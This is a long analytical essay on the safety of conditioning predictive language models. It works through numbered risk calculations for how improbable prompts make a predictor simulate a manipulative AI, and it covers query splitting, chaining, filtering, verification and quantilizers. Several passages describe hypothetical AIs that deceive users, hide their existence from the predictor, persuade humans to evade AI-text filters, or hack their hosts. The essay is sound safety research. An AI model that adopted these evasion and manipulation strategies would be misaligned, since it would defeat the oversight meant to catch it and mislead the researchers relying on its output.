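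How long a predicted world stays natural depends on how likely such an AI is to appear each year. Suppose the chance is 5% in every year that begins without one. The probability that the predicted world is still natural is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, after ten years, 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50 years. A ten-year risk of only 5% would require a yearly chance of about 0.5%, and even then fewer than 1 in 100 predicted worlds would stay natural for a thousand years.

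The two risks compound when the condition describes the end of the period. Suppose the user asks for a good paper dated ten years ahead, which has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing if the world stays natural. An AI that arises in the sixth year can fake that paper as easily as one that existed from the start, so n × 0.6 replaces n in the formula. At n = 0.99, this three-bit request returns a natural answer only 15% of the time. If the three-bit condition instead concerned the first day, such as a new law on research funding, only an AI that already existed could have arranged it, and the answer would be natural 55% of the time (93% × 60%). Hubinger and colleagues also argue, without giving figures, that the further ahead the prediction reaches, the less improbable a condition has to be before the model starts predicting a deceptive AI.

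A constant yearly risk is a simplification. A forecaster who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task, to arrive in about 25 years might give it almost no chance in the next ten.

### Buying time with predicted research

james.lucassen and evhub use a forecast of this kind to work out what predicted research is worth. In their example, researchers expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect AGI in 25. Both dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years. The researchers succeed if alignment comes first.

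On average, alignment arrives ten years too late. If the two dates are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 years, and alignment comes first 7.9% of the time, so success requires 3.7 bits of optimisation. Predicted research that saves ten years closes the average gap and raises the chance of success to 50%, a gain of 2.7 bits.

These figures are sensitive to the assumption that the two dates are independent. If the same events tend to bring both dates forward, alignment is less likely to come before AGI by luck. With a correlation of 0.5 between the dates, the starting chance is only 2.3%, or 5.5 bits away.

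A manipulated answer does extra harm only in futures where the researchers would otherwise have succeeded. So if a natural answer would raise the chance of success from p to q, the query is worth making as long as the risk of manipulation is below 1 − p/q. For a query that saves the first ten years, this limit is 84%. A user who has already saved 15 years has a 76% chance of success, and saving another five would raise it to 92%, so the limit for that query is 17%. As james.lucassen and evhub observe, stopping becomes a better option with every query that goes well, so a sensible user eventually stops.

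The same forecast also determines the risk of a long prediction. Suppose a single unconditional query returns all the research of the next T years and saves exactly T years. Let n be 0.99, and suppose every AGI that arrives in the predicted world is manipulative.

| Years of research requested | Chance that the answer is natural | Chance of success if it is | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
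| None | – | – | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 49% |
| 15 | 97% | 76% | 74% |
| 20 | 83% | 92% | 77% |
| 25 | 50% | 98% | 49% |

The best single request is for about 18 years, which gives a 79% chance of success. The table overstates the predictor's value, because a text can't pass on everything researchers learn in 18 years. It also treats the date of AGI in the predicted world as independent of the date in the real one.

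### One request or two

A user who needs an improbable result can also divide the request. james.lucassen and evhub consider a plan with two independent steps, which succeed with probabilities x1 and x2. The user can ask for both results in one query or for each in a separate query.

Suppose n is 0.99 and each of two steps has a 10% chance. A joint query conditions on an event of probability 1 in 100, and its answer is natural 50% of the time. Each separate query conditions on an event of probability 1 in 10, and its answer is natural 91% of the time. If the two risks of manipulation are independent, both separate answers are natural 82% of the time.

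Separate queries aren't always better. Their chance of success is

[n·x1 / (n·x1 + 1 − n)] × [n·x2 / (n·x2 + 1 − n)],

and the joint query's is

n·x1·x2 / (n·x1·x2 + 1 − n).

Dividing both by n·x1·x2 and cross-multiplying, the separate queries win when

n(n·x1·x2 + 1 − n) > (n·x1 + 1 − n)(n·x2 + 1 − n).

The right-hand side multiplies out to n²·x1·x2 + n(1 − n)(x1 + x2) + (1 − n)². The first term also appears on the left, so it cancels. Dividing what remains by n(1 − n) leaves

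x1 + x2 < 2 − 1/n.

At n = 0.99 the threshold is just under 0.99. Two steps with a 10% chance each add up to 0.2, far below it. The post's example has an easy step with a 90% chance and a hard one with a 10% chance, which add up to 1, just above it. There the joint query succeeds 89.9% of the time and the separate queries 89.8%. Removing the easy step from the joint query makes the hard step's answer slightly safer, but asking for the easy step separately exposes the user again to the 1% chance that a manipulative AI already exists.

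The same threshold, 2 − 1/n, determines whether to simulate a whole plan or carry it out. If the two probabilities add up to less than the threshold, separate queries are best. If their sum is above it but their product is below it, one joint query is best. If their product is also above it, it is best to carry out the plan without simulating it.

james.lucassen and evhub also considered simulating one step and carrying out the other, and were surprised to find that a joint query always beats this. In their example, simulating the hard step and carrying out the easy one succeeds 82% of the time, eight points less than asking for everything. A query for the hard step alone is a little safer, but the user then still has to get the easy step right, with a 10% chance of failing. The comparison assumes that a failed step is final. A user who can notice the failure and try again loses much less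 by doing the easy part in person.

If the steps are not independent, the joint query depends on the chance that both succeed. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of success, but the second usually succeeds when the first does, so both succeed 8% of the time. The joint query is then natural 89% of the time, which is better than two separate queries.

### The ceiling applies to each query

At n = 0.99, a single query can gain at most 6.6 bits. Dividing the request gets around this limit, because it applies to each query, not to the total. Suppose a result is 20 bits away and consists of independent, equally difficult parts, and that each answer has an independent risk of manipulation.

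| Number of queries | Bits asked for in each | Chance that one answer is natural | Chance that all are natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 96% | 67% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 97% | 69% |
| 20 | 1 | 98% | 67% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 99% | 57% |

Ten two-bit requests raise the chance of success from about 1 in a million to 67%, a gain of 19.4 bits. Very small requests are inefficient because each one repeats the 1% risk that exists before any condition is applied. When that risk is small, the best size is about 1.4 bits per query. At that size, each bit of the total reduces the remaining chance of success by about 2%, whereas in a single query each bit halves the odds of a natural answer. A 100-bit result divided into about 70 requests would still be entirely natural 15% of the time.

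Dividing a request into parts is the most serious exception to the claim that a predictor can supply only a few bits. However, it works only when the problem can be split into parts of about one or two bits each and the solutions to those parts fit together.

Dividing a long period of research into shorter queries helps less reliably. Suppose a user wants 20 years of research on separate subjects. With a constant 5% yearly risk and n = 0.99, one 20-year query is natural 35% of the time. Two ten-year queries do no better, and twenty one-year queries do worse, because the yearly risks are the same and each query adds another initial 1% risk. With the forecast of AGI in about 25 years, one 20-year query is natural 83% of the time, two ten-year queries are both natural 98% of the time, and twenty one-year queries are all natural 82% of the time. This agrees with james.lucassen and evhub's advice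 to fit as much work as possible into each simulation but stop before the chance of an AI arising in it begins to climb.

### Whether alignment divides

In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn distinguishes broad problems, which split into many parallel subproblems, from deep ones, which need a long sequence of ideas. For a broad problem, he suggests running many five-year queries in parallel. In some, the user would ask for the AI Alignment Forum as it will look five years from now. In others, the user would condition on researchers having spent more of their time on a topic the user thinks important, or ask what the researchers wish they had done instead. Hubinger and colleagues add that users can also ask for promising ways to divide the research.

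A thousand five-year queries might return thousands of years of work, but no line of research in it would run for more than five years.

*A note about differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that time for sequential work is the scarce resource in alignment. In its simplified model, the problem needs 25 years of work that must happen in sequence and 900 years of work that many people can do in parallel. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves too little time to solve the problem, even if all 900 years of parallel work get done in exchange. The post is aimed at people who advance AI capabilities and hope that alignment research will benefit, but the distinction between sequential and parallel work applies equally to predicted researchers.

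In the post's clearest examples, a large group of people can divide the work of studying an artificial mind to understand what it is thinking, but not the work of finding the right concepts for a theory of minds or optimisation. The post argues that Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry needed somebody to withdraw for years and rework the foundations. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anybody can see past them, and if it needed three such rounds, they would not fit into five years, however many people joined.

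These examples from the history of science don't establish how much of alignment is like that. If most of it is, dividing the request would produce many observations but few of the ideas that make sense of them. A user could ask for a world in which somebody had the crucial idea 20 years early, but that condition is improbable, so asking for it uses up bits of optimisation like any other improbable condition.

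### Feeding answers back

The obvious way to get more depth is to chain queries. The user asks for the next five years of research, then conditions on that research existing today and asks for another five years. Jermyn thinks this almost guarantees that the model will predict a powerful AI. The reason, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that a year of research is far less likely to appear overnight than over a year.

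Suppose that a natural world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing five years' worth of new research today, perhaps because a secret project publishes everything at once, and a 1 in a million chance of producing ten years' worth. The first query in the chain has no condition. The second has a ten-bit condition, so at n = 0.99 its answer is natural at most 9% of the time. The third has a 20-bit condition, and its answer is natural about 0.01% of the time. Asking directly for ten years of research would have been safer than making the second query, even with a 5% yearly risk of a new AI, because 60% of predicted worlds would go ten years without one.

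Chaining therefore undoes the benefit of dividing the request. Each query has to account for everything already obtained, so the bits accumulate in the condition instead of being spread over separate queries. james.lucassen and evhub list how to chain simulations safely as an open question. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this problem rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which many copies of a model split a question into smaller ones and pass the answers along.

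The improbability stops growing once so much research has appeared with no apparent source that the model will correctly infer that a predictive model like itself produced it. Hubinger and colleagues regard that as dangerous too, because the predictor it infers to be most likely may not be an aligned one. A chain also gives a model that isn't perfectly myopic an incentive to choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. Even a model that optimises only its current prediction might do this if it is uncertain which link of the chain it is predicting.

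Jermyn allows a weaker kind of sequence, in which the user reads an answer and uses it to choose the next question. Suppose predicted researchers write that they should have pursued a different approach, one that had a 1 in 8 chance of being chosen. The user can then condition on researchers pursuing it from the start, which takes three bits instead of the ten or more needed to import their results. james.lucassen and evhub similarly recommend looking for past choices that were wrong in hindsight and depended on random details, because the better choice was then never very improbable. The new researchers avoid a dead end, but they start from today's knowledge and have the same five years.

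A commenter on Wentworth's argument proposed repeating a single day instead. A simulated researcher wakes up on the same date repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds but with a written record of all the work done in them. The outside world never moves past that date, so a future AI has no time to arise. If the predictor treats the record as an observation about the world, it faces the usual problem, because years of notes in the researcher's own handwriting are very unlikely to appear overnight. The proposal therefore needs a model that takes the notes as given and predicts only what the researcher would write next.

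### Many samples from one predictor

Repeating a day 3,650 times gives ten years of work. Whether that is safer than one ten-year prediction depends on how the risks of the rounds are related. If the yearly risk of an AI arising is 5%, the risk on a given day is about 0.014%. If each round carried that risk independently, the chance that all 3,650 were natural would be 60%, the same as for a single ten-year prediction.

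Hubinger and colleagues state that if each sample has an independent chance p of coming from a manipulative AI, a user can draw only about 1/p samples before expecting to meet one. With p = 1%, that is 100 samples, and the chance that none of them comes from such an AI is 37%. A user who will accept a total risk of 5% can draw only five. Taking the best of 1,024 papers, which gains up to ten bits from an ordinary model, would almost certainly put a manipulated paper in front of the reader.

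The limit is much looser if the risks are correlated, which can happen when the predictor has much better information than the user about whether a manipulative AI exists. Suppose the user thinks there is a 1% chance that one does, while the predictor already assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. Then either every sample comes from a manipulated world or none does, so a thousand samples carry the same 1% risk as one. In this extreme case, improbable conditions add no risk either, because if the predictor assigns probability 1 to its world being natural, conditioning on something else doesn't change that.

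A real predictor would be somewhere in between. Suppose the user is 99% confident that the predictor assigns manipulation a probability of 1 in 10,000, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor assigns it 99%. The average risk for one sample is still 1%, but 100 samples have a 98% chance of all being natural, compared with 37% if the risks were independent.

james.lucassen and evhub point out that a manipulative AI could work against this. If the predictor sees the world only through the internet, an AI can keep signs of its existence off the internet. Worlds with and without a hidden AI then look alike, so the predictor can't tell which it is in and has to give each some probability. Hiding leaves the average probability of such an AI unchanged, but it makes the samples more independent and so makes repeated queries more dangerous. How far the predictor could still reduce its uncertainty,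 given that the AI has to interfere with events to satisfy the user's conditions, is a question they leave open.

An advantage of independent samples is that the user can compare them. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn suggested asking for several versions of his textbook from the year 4000, under slightly different histories, and checking them against each other. Hubinger and colleagues consider taking a majority vote over similar runs. If each of three answers has an independent 7.5% chance of manipulation, at least two are manipulated only 1.6% of the time. Voting requires answers short enough to compare automatically, because a person who reads all three versions of a textbook is exposed to any that are manipulated. It also requires that producing a manipulated answer does no harm in itself, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might predict an AI that tries to hack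 the computers it is running on. Although correlation between answers makes it safer to run many queries, it also makes voting useless, because three answers from the same manipulated world would agree.

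## Ways to make more bits safe

Dividing a request keeps each part below the safe limit but does not raise the limit. Other proposals try to raise it, often by adding a condition that makes an AI takeover less likely in the predicted world. The condition's own bits count toward the limit, because a manipulative AI that already exists can stage the condition along with everything else. Adding it helps only if it rules out a larger share of the manipulated worlds than of the natural ones.

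### A condition that helps and one that doesn't

Suppose the natural prior n is 0.99, a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of arising in each year that begins without one, and a user asks for ten years of research. With no condition, the answer is natural 59% of the time.

The user could add that a trade war cuts off the supply of advanced chips at the start of the period. Suppose this has a default chance of 1 in 8 and lowers the yearly chance of a misaligned AI to 0.5%. The user could instead add that a disaster destroys nearly all the advanced chip factories. Suppose this lowers the yearly chance by the same amount but has a default chance of only 1 in 1,024.

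| Condition | Natural worlds left | Worlds left where an AI arises later | Worlds left with an AI from the start | Chance that the answer is natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 39.7% | 1% | 59% |
| Trade war | 11.8% | 0.6% | 1% | 88% |
| Factory disaster | 0.09% | 0.005% | 1% | 8% |

The trade war passes the test because it reduces the natural worlds by a factor of about 5 and the manipulated ones by a factor of about 25. The disaster reduces the manipulated worlds by a factor of about 40 but the natural ones by a factor of about 645, so the user would do much better without it. With these figures, an event that slows AI this much is worth adding only if its default chance is above about 1 in 60.

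Hubinger and colleagues suggest several events that might qualify, including the loss of chip factories, much higher computing prices, a catastrophic solar flare and an AI winter, which is a long slump in AI research and investment. The events must slow AI a good deal without seeming too improbable to the predictor, but they don't have to be desirable. The most extreme suggestion is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time with no risk of anyone building an AI.

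The test concerns only who wrote the answer. After a nuclear war, researchers may have little time for alignment, and an AI winter could also end funding for safety research. An event that halves the chance of useful work cancels one of the bits it saved.

A user can also reduce the risk of a later AI by asking about a nearer date, which requires no extra event. Suppose that, in a world that stays natural, a useful partial result has a 1 in 2 chance of appearing within ten years and a 1 in 4 chance of appearing within two. Asking for it two years ahead instead of ten raises the chance of a natural answer from 42% to 68%. But suppose a full solution, the request that worried Hubinger and colleagues, has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing within ten years and only a 1 in 1,000 chance within one. Asking for it one year ahead instead of ten lowers the chance of a natural answer from 15% to under 2%.

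### The AI that is already there

In the table, the worlds with an AI from the start stay at 1% whatever the user adds. This is the baseline that Hubinger and colleagues describe, and it sets a floor under the risk. Even if an event with default chance d ruled out every later AI, the chance of a manipulated answer would still be

(1 − n) / (nd + 1 − n).

At n = 0.99 this is 7.5% for an event with a 1 in 8 chance, and it can never fall below 1%.

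The floor also limits how many such events are worth combining. Suppose the user adds a second event to the trade war, and this event is independent, has a 1 in 8 chance, and lowers the yearly risk by another factor of ten. Later AIs then almost disappear, but only one natural world in 64 meets both conditions. The chance of a natural answer falls from 88% to 60%, about where it was with no condition.

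A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* suspected that a world without simulations would have a hidden AI behind it, and so preferred to predict only worlds that are fairly probable given the world today.

Jermyn proposes making large changes in sequence so that they need fewer bits. First an event such as an American ban on exporting AI chip designs delays powerful AI, then society turns against building it, and then the long research begins. The delay gives an unlikely cultural change more time to happen naturally. If a movement strong enough to stop AI has a 1% chance of arising in each decade, thirty years without AI instead of ten would raise its chance from 1% to 3%, so it would need 1.6 fewer bits. But if the export ban itself needs three bits, the ban and the movement together are less likely than the movement alone was in ten years. The plan can still reduce the danger from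 later AIs, but against one that already exists, it helps only if the delay is long or the event that causes it is quite likely.

Jermyn's two-thousand-year research ban in *Conditioning Generative Models* would have to be very reliable. For 95% of the predicted worlds to stay natural that long, the yearly chance of a misaligned AI would have to be no more than about 1 in 39,000. However, the ban starts in 2000, when a hidden superintelligence was much less likely than at the time of the query.

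### Older data and filtered data

An earlier starting date lowers the floor, which is the chance that a manipulative AI already exists. Hubinger and colleagues consider training a predictor only on data from before some date and asking it about nothing later than the present. If the chance of an existing manipulative AI was 1 in 10,000 at that date instead of 1 in 100, the limit for even odds rises from 6.6 bits to 13.3. This approach passes the test without any added condition.

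The user then has to give up some of those bits to get anything useful. A predictor trained on data up to 2015 and asked for the next seven years of research will, by default, describe something like the research people actually did in those years, which anybody can already read. To get something better, the user has to condition on history having gone better, for example on a large alignment institute having opened in 2016. A prediction of future research can be useful without such a condition, because even an ordinary five years of it would be new to the user.

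Hubinger and colleagues themselves worry that the restriction could make the model much less competitive, since it gives up both recent data and questions about the future. One partial remedy is to build datasets now that are large and varied enough for developers to keep using for years. Another is to train on all available data and still ask about an alternative past. But if a user conditions on a nuclear war in 2020, a model with data up to 2022 has two years of evidence that no such war took place. The model might treat the war as hypothetical, or it might treat the text as fiction or as evidence that a superintelligence has tampered with the record. Nobody knows how to tell in advance which of these a given model will do.

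Even if a model's data stops before the present, its predictions may still reflect the fact that somebody later built it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model would treat its own existence as fixed and predict only histories that lead to the creation of a powerful predictor.

Instead of removing recent data, a developer could remove the data that makes a manipulative AI seem likely, a strategy that james.lucassen and evhub list. This could lower the risk even if the removed material were true, because the danger comes from the probability the predictor gives to a manipulative AI being the author of the text. The model would be less capable, though, and its research may no longer be good enough to help. Hubinger and colleagues mention a similar filter that would remove whatever contradicts the user's condition, so that the training data makes the condition look ordinary. It works only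 if the model doesn't discover the filter and start predicting that instead. james.lucassen and evhub list as an open question whether shaping a model's beliefs in this way is any safer than stating a condition in the prompt.

A third filter would remove all text written by AIs. The hope is that the model learns to describe a world where AIs exist but never write anything it has to predict. Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

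- If any AI text gets through the filter, the data no longer supports the rule "never predict AI text".
- Nobody knows how to control which rule a model learns from filtered data.
- A superintelligence could persuade a person to write what it wanted, and that text would pass the filter.

The last objection is the most serious because even a perfect filter would not answer it.

### Lowering the improbability of the request

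Users can also keep n fixed and ask for fewer bits. Using the broadest sufficient condition always passes the test, because it gives up only details the user did not need.

james.lucassen and evhub ask whether users could also make an unusual plan less improbable by committing to it beforehand. Suppose that a research group would normally have a one in a million chance of adopting some plan. If it promises to roll an eight-sided die and adopt the plan on a 1, a predictor that trusts the promise gives the plan a 1 in 8 chance. Conditioning on it then takes three bits instead of 20. But the group has to keep its promise in the real world one time in eight. The die in their question has a billion sides, which makes that burden negligible, but a condition that the die shows a 1 then takes 30 bits. That many bits would be safe only if an AI in the predicted world could hardly ever fake the roll.

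A more direct idea is to ask the predictor for a guide to using predictors. Hubinger and colleagues think that people are more likely to make progress on this than to solve alignment outright, so the request takes fewer bits. Suppose that a good guide takes three bits and the research the user wants takes ten. Asking for the research directly gives a natural answer 8.8% of the time. If the guide shows how to get the research with a four-bit request, and the risks are independent, both answers are natural 80% of the time. If the research took only three bits without the guide, the guide would not be worth requesting, because it would carry the same 7.5% risk as the research and the user would then face a further risk in asking for the research.

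The guide needs as much trust as any other answer, so this approach cannot supply the first safe request. The guide might also report that the predicted researchers found no safe method. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a careful laboratory could use up its lead over competitors building a powerful predictor, then learn that it should not use the predictor. They therefore want people to work on the question beforehand. That work also makes later success more likely, which makes the guide safer to request. If it raised the chance of a good guide from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, the risk of manipulation would fall from 24% to 7.5%.

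Their paper prompted little of this work. A later LessWrong post, *the case for predictive models*, says that reactions were mostly positive but discussion was minimal and the ideas largely failed to gain traction, which it attributes partly to the paper's length. A comment accompanying the post still calls a predictor that predicts a deceptive AI a "huge and important problem".

The simplest way to lower the number of bits is to ask for less improvement. If the best paper a model can write is three bits away, conditioning on a ten-bit paper raises the chance of manipulation from 7.5% to 91% and improves nothing. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring output quality along the list, and stopping when it no longer improves. Measuring also carries some risk. If the risks are independent, a user who reads one answer at each step from one bit to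 five has a 57% chance of seeing only natural answers, compared with 76% for a single five-bit request. Some of the scoring would therefore have to be automatic.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that no choice of conditions can safely produce work that no conceivable human society could do, because the model would predict with certainty that an AI had done it. Their remedies aim to extend the safe range from what an ordinary person could do to what the best possible group of people could do. This reduces the danger from AI only if some task that would make a real difference is beyond ordinary people but within that group's ability. Asking for less also means getting less out of the same model, which gives a developer facing competition a reason to build a larger one that may be more dangerous.

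### Choosing the condition at random

In the comments on the post by james.lucassen and evhub, Jermyn suggested a way to get more bits without aiming for less. If ten strategies would work equally well and the user picks one at random, an AI that can stage only one of them has at most a 1 in 10 chance of matching the user's choice. Jermyn thought the number of strategies could be much larger, and that perhaps any of 1,000 weather patterns would push politics in a useful direction.

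james.lucassen replied with an example that has four interventions, each equally helpful. If a single intervention has a default chance of 1/4 and the user always conditions on it, the odds shift by a factor of four towards a manipulative AI. If all four have a chance of 1/4 and the user picks one at random, the AI matches the choice one time in four. That is no more often than chance would, so the odds don't shift at all.

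The AI has to guess only if the interventions are mutually exclusive. But four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them would happen anyway. The user would have had the same help without the condition.

He then lowered each chance to 1/8, so that half of all natural worlds contain none of the four.

| Condition | Chance in a natural world | Chance in a manipulated world | Shift in the odds towards manipulation |
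|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed intervention at 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 times |
| A random one of four at 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | none |
| A random one of four at 1/8 each | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 times |
| "One of the four happens", at 1/8 each | 1/2 | 1 | 2 times |

The last two rows match, so rolling a die outside the model is no better than stating a weaker condition and letting the model choose. He wrote that it gives up bits of search "and so it has to pay less". Jermyn accepted this and restated the lesson as a rule to use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. james.lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, because more complicated cases might still offer a gain without a matching loss.

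Part of that proof is simple. Let u be the chance that at least one condition on the user's list is met in a natural world. An AI that knows the list can copy the natural worlds in which this happens, staging each condition as often as it occurs in them. Each condition is then 1/u times as likely in a manipulated world as in a natural one. Whichever condition the user draws, seeing it met multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/u, the same factor as for the broad condition "at least one of these happens". Drawing at random is therefore no safer against such an AI than using the broad condition, even if the conditions overlap or differ in probability.

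If the conditions can all happen together, drawing one at random is worse than using the broad condition that at least one of them happens. Suppose the four events are independent and each has a 1/8 chance. The AI can stage all four, so it matches every draw and the odds shift by a factor of eight, as they would for one fixed event. The broad condition has a 41% chance and shifts the odds by a factor of only 2.4.

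This argument doesn't cover an AI that doesn't know the list. If the AI thinks the user might choose among eight exclusive events at 1/8 each, but the user considers only four, it matches the choice one time in eight and the odds don't shift. This benefit depends on the AI's ignorance, which the user would need some reason to expect. The conditions may also differ in how much they help. The user could draw the most useful ones more often, and the AI could respond by staging those more often, but neither participant worked out who would gain.

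Drawing at random still has a practical use. The news articles in a prompt describe definite events, so it is hard to write a convincing set that leaves open which of four events happened. A user can instead write one set of articles for each of four mutually exclusive events, each with probability 1/8, and draw a set at random. At n = 0.99, this gives a natural answer 98% of the time, compared with 92.5% if the user always uses the same set.

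### Answers that are safe from any source

The remaining proposals accept that an AI may have written the answer and try to make that matter less. If a user demands a proof that a computer can check, the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. This removes the ceiling on the bits gained, because a correct answer from a manipulative AI would count as a success. For example, a user could ask for the two prime factors of a very large number and check them by multiplying.

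In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn thinks users could plausibly have proof checkers they rightly trust. Hubinger and colleagues expect this approach to fail because people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI, and any checking system probably has weaknesses, especially if a person looks at the output afterwards.

The checks would have to catch almost every harmful answer. With a ten-bit request at n = 0.99, 91% of the answers come from a manipulative AI. If one harmful answer in ten gets past the checks, the user faces a 9% chance of disaster. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 0.1%. Testing the checker on ordinary mistakes would not show how often harmful answers get past it, because the AI would choose its answer to do so.

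A user could reduce the exposure by having a computer check the proof and report only whether it is valid. As with Armstrong's short lists of answers, the AI could then pass on very little. But people would have to write the theorem themselves, and they would learn that it is true without seeing the ideas behind it. For alignment, stating the theorem may take most of the effort. Jermyn's textbook contains proofs that its methods produce aligned AI, and a machine could check them only if somebody defined "aligned" precisely enough.

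### Making it likelier that the AI is aligned

A user could instead try to ensure that any AI in the predicted world is good. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on all the major laboratories adopting a safer way to build AI, such as imitative amplification or whole brain emulation. Imitative amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the model to help. Whole brain emulation runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

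Suppose that an AI able to take over has a 5% chance of arising each year, and that one in ten such AIs would be aligned, or six in ten if the laboratories adopted the safer method. Suppose also that the laboratories have a 1 in 4 chance of adopting it by default, and that there is a 1% chance that a manipulative AI already exists. Conditioning on the safer method then raises the share of ten-year answers that come from people or an aligned AI from 63% to 81%. If the chance of adoption were only 1 in 64, conditioning would lower the share to 51%, and the condition would fail the test.

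Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning can help even users who know how to build an aligned AI and could build it themselves, because a condition can supply things the real world lacks, such as better coordination between laboratories or more thorough testing. Users might not need to know the method, since they could condition on developers announcing that a technique works, with only a superficial description of it. If the predictor gives the technique some chance of working, the announcement raises that probability. If it gives the technique no chance, it attributes the announcement to the developers being mistaken or to somebody manipulating them.

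Hubinger and colleagues think this approach depends too much on having a really good idea for aligning powerful AI, and they don't believe anybody has one. They think it is more useful as a backstop. A user who tries to exclude AI altogether can also specify that if anybody did build an AI, the accepted way to do so would be fairly safe.

Some AIs that already exist in predicted worlds might also be friendly, and they might stage research for outside readers as readily as hostile ones. james.lucassen and evhub ask whether this helps enough to matter. If a quarter of these AIs were friendly, every limit would rise by about 0.4 bits.

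Even in a world full of aligned AI, there is a danger that a forecast could bring about what it predicts. For example, if a model forecasts that a share price will fall, people may sell and make it fall. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor could come to favour forecasts that push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. Telling the predictor that nobody will read its output doesn't fully prevent this, because other AIs in the predicted world may anticipate the output and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI, even aligned AI, which is a stricter condition than avoiding manipulation alone would require.

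## The same limit in quantilizers and penalised training

When the natural prior is 0.99, a three-bit request raises the chance of a manipulated answer from 1% to 7.5%. The size of that increase follows from a rule that covers every bad event and every kind of conditioning. For a condition E and a bad event B,

P(B given E) = P(B and E) / P(E) ≤ P(B) / P(E),

because B and E together cannot be more likely than B alone. If E has probability 2^−b, conditioning on it multiplies the chance of any bad event by at most 2^b. Three bits can make a disaster at most eight times as likely, and ten bits at most 1,024 times.

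Conditioning on E multiplies the probability of a bad event B by exactly P(E given B) / P(E), so the factor depends on how often the condition holds when the bad event happens. A manipulative AI always meets the condition, so its probability is multiplied by the maximum factor, 1 / P(E). If papers with a certain subtle error win the required endorsements half the time, the probability of the error is multiplied by half that. An earthquake that has nothing to do with alignment papers stays as likely as before.

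The ten-bit request from the earlier table also follows the rule. The predictor gives its condition a total probability of 1.1%, mostly from worlds with a manipulative AI, so conditioning on it applies only 6.5 bits of optimisation to the predictor's distribution. Multiplying 1% by 2^6.5 gives the 91% risk in the table.

The rule is useful because nobody has to list the bad events in advance. Limiting the bits also limits the increase in dangers that no one has thought of. Jessica Taylor designed a decision rule around this idea.

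### Taylor's quantilizer

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a proposal by Taylor, who was a research fellow there. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only from actions in the base distribution.

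The utility it ranks by is a proxy, meaning a score that stands in for what the designers want and may leave out something important. Picking from the best fraction q amounts to conditioning on an event of probability q. A quantilizer therefore supplies log2(1/q) bits, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If D is the base distribution, Q is the quantilizer's distribution, and each action a has a hidden cost h(a) that is never negative, then

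Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of its base distribution has at most ten times that distribution's expected hidden cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Suppose a company quantilizes over the research plans its staff would propose. One plan in 32 scores as valuable and is worth one unit, and the rest are worth nothing. One plan in a million leads to a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm, which the score ignores. The average hidden harm of a staff plan is then 0.01 units.

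| Fraction q | Bits | Average value by the score | Hidden cost at most | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1/32 | 5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1/128 | 7 | 1 | 1.28 | −0.28 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 1 | 10.24 | −9.24 |

Up to five bits, each bit doubles both the value and the greatest possible hidden cost. After that, only the cost can grow. If valuable plans were ten bits away instead of five, their average contribution to the base distribution would be 0.001 units, a tenth of the hidden cost. The guarantee would then be negative at every q and get worse with each bit. Quantilizing can only magnify the benefit of a base distribution that was already worth following. Hubinger and colleagues reached a very similar conclusion about predictors.

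### Where the cost bound is too loose

The bound on a bad event's probability is uninformative once b exceeds log₂(1/p), where p is the event's probability without selection. If ordinary staff plans end in disaster one time in 1,000, a ten-bit quantilizer could cause a disaster every time without violating the bound. The true risk might be far lower. If the score is unrelated to the hidden cost, selection leaves the average cost at 0.01, and the bound for q = 1/1,024 is about a thousand times too high.

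*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a setting that allows a better bound. Some states are corrupt and report a high reward when the true reward is zero. An agent picks at random from all the states whose reported reward is at least δ. If 1,000 states qualify, ten of them corrupt, and δ is 0.9, the agent's true reward averages at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. A maximiser could settle permanently in one of the ten corrupt states. Random choice does well here because honest high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and no single mistake loses more than one unit of reward.

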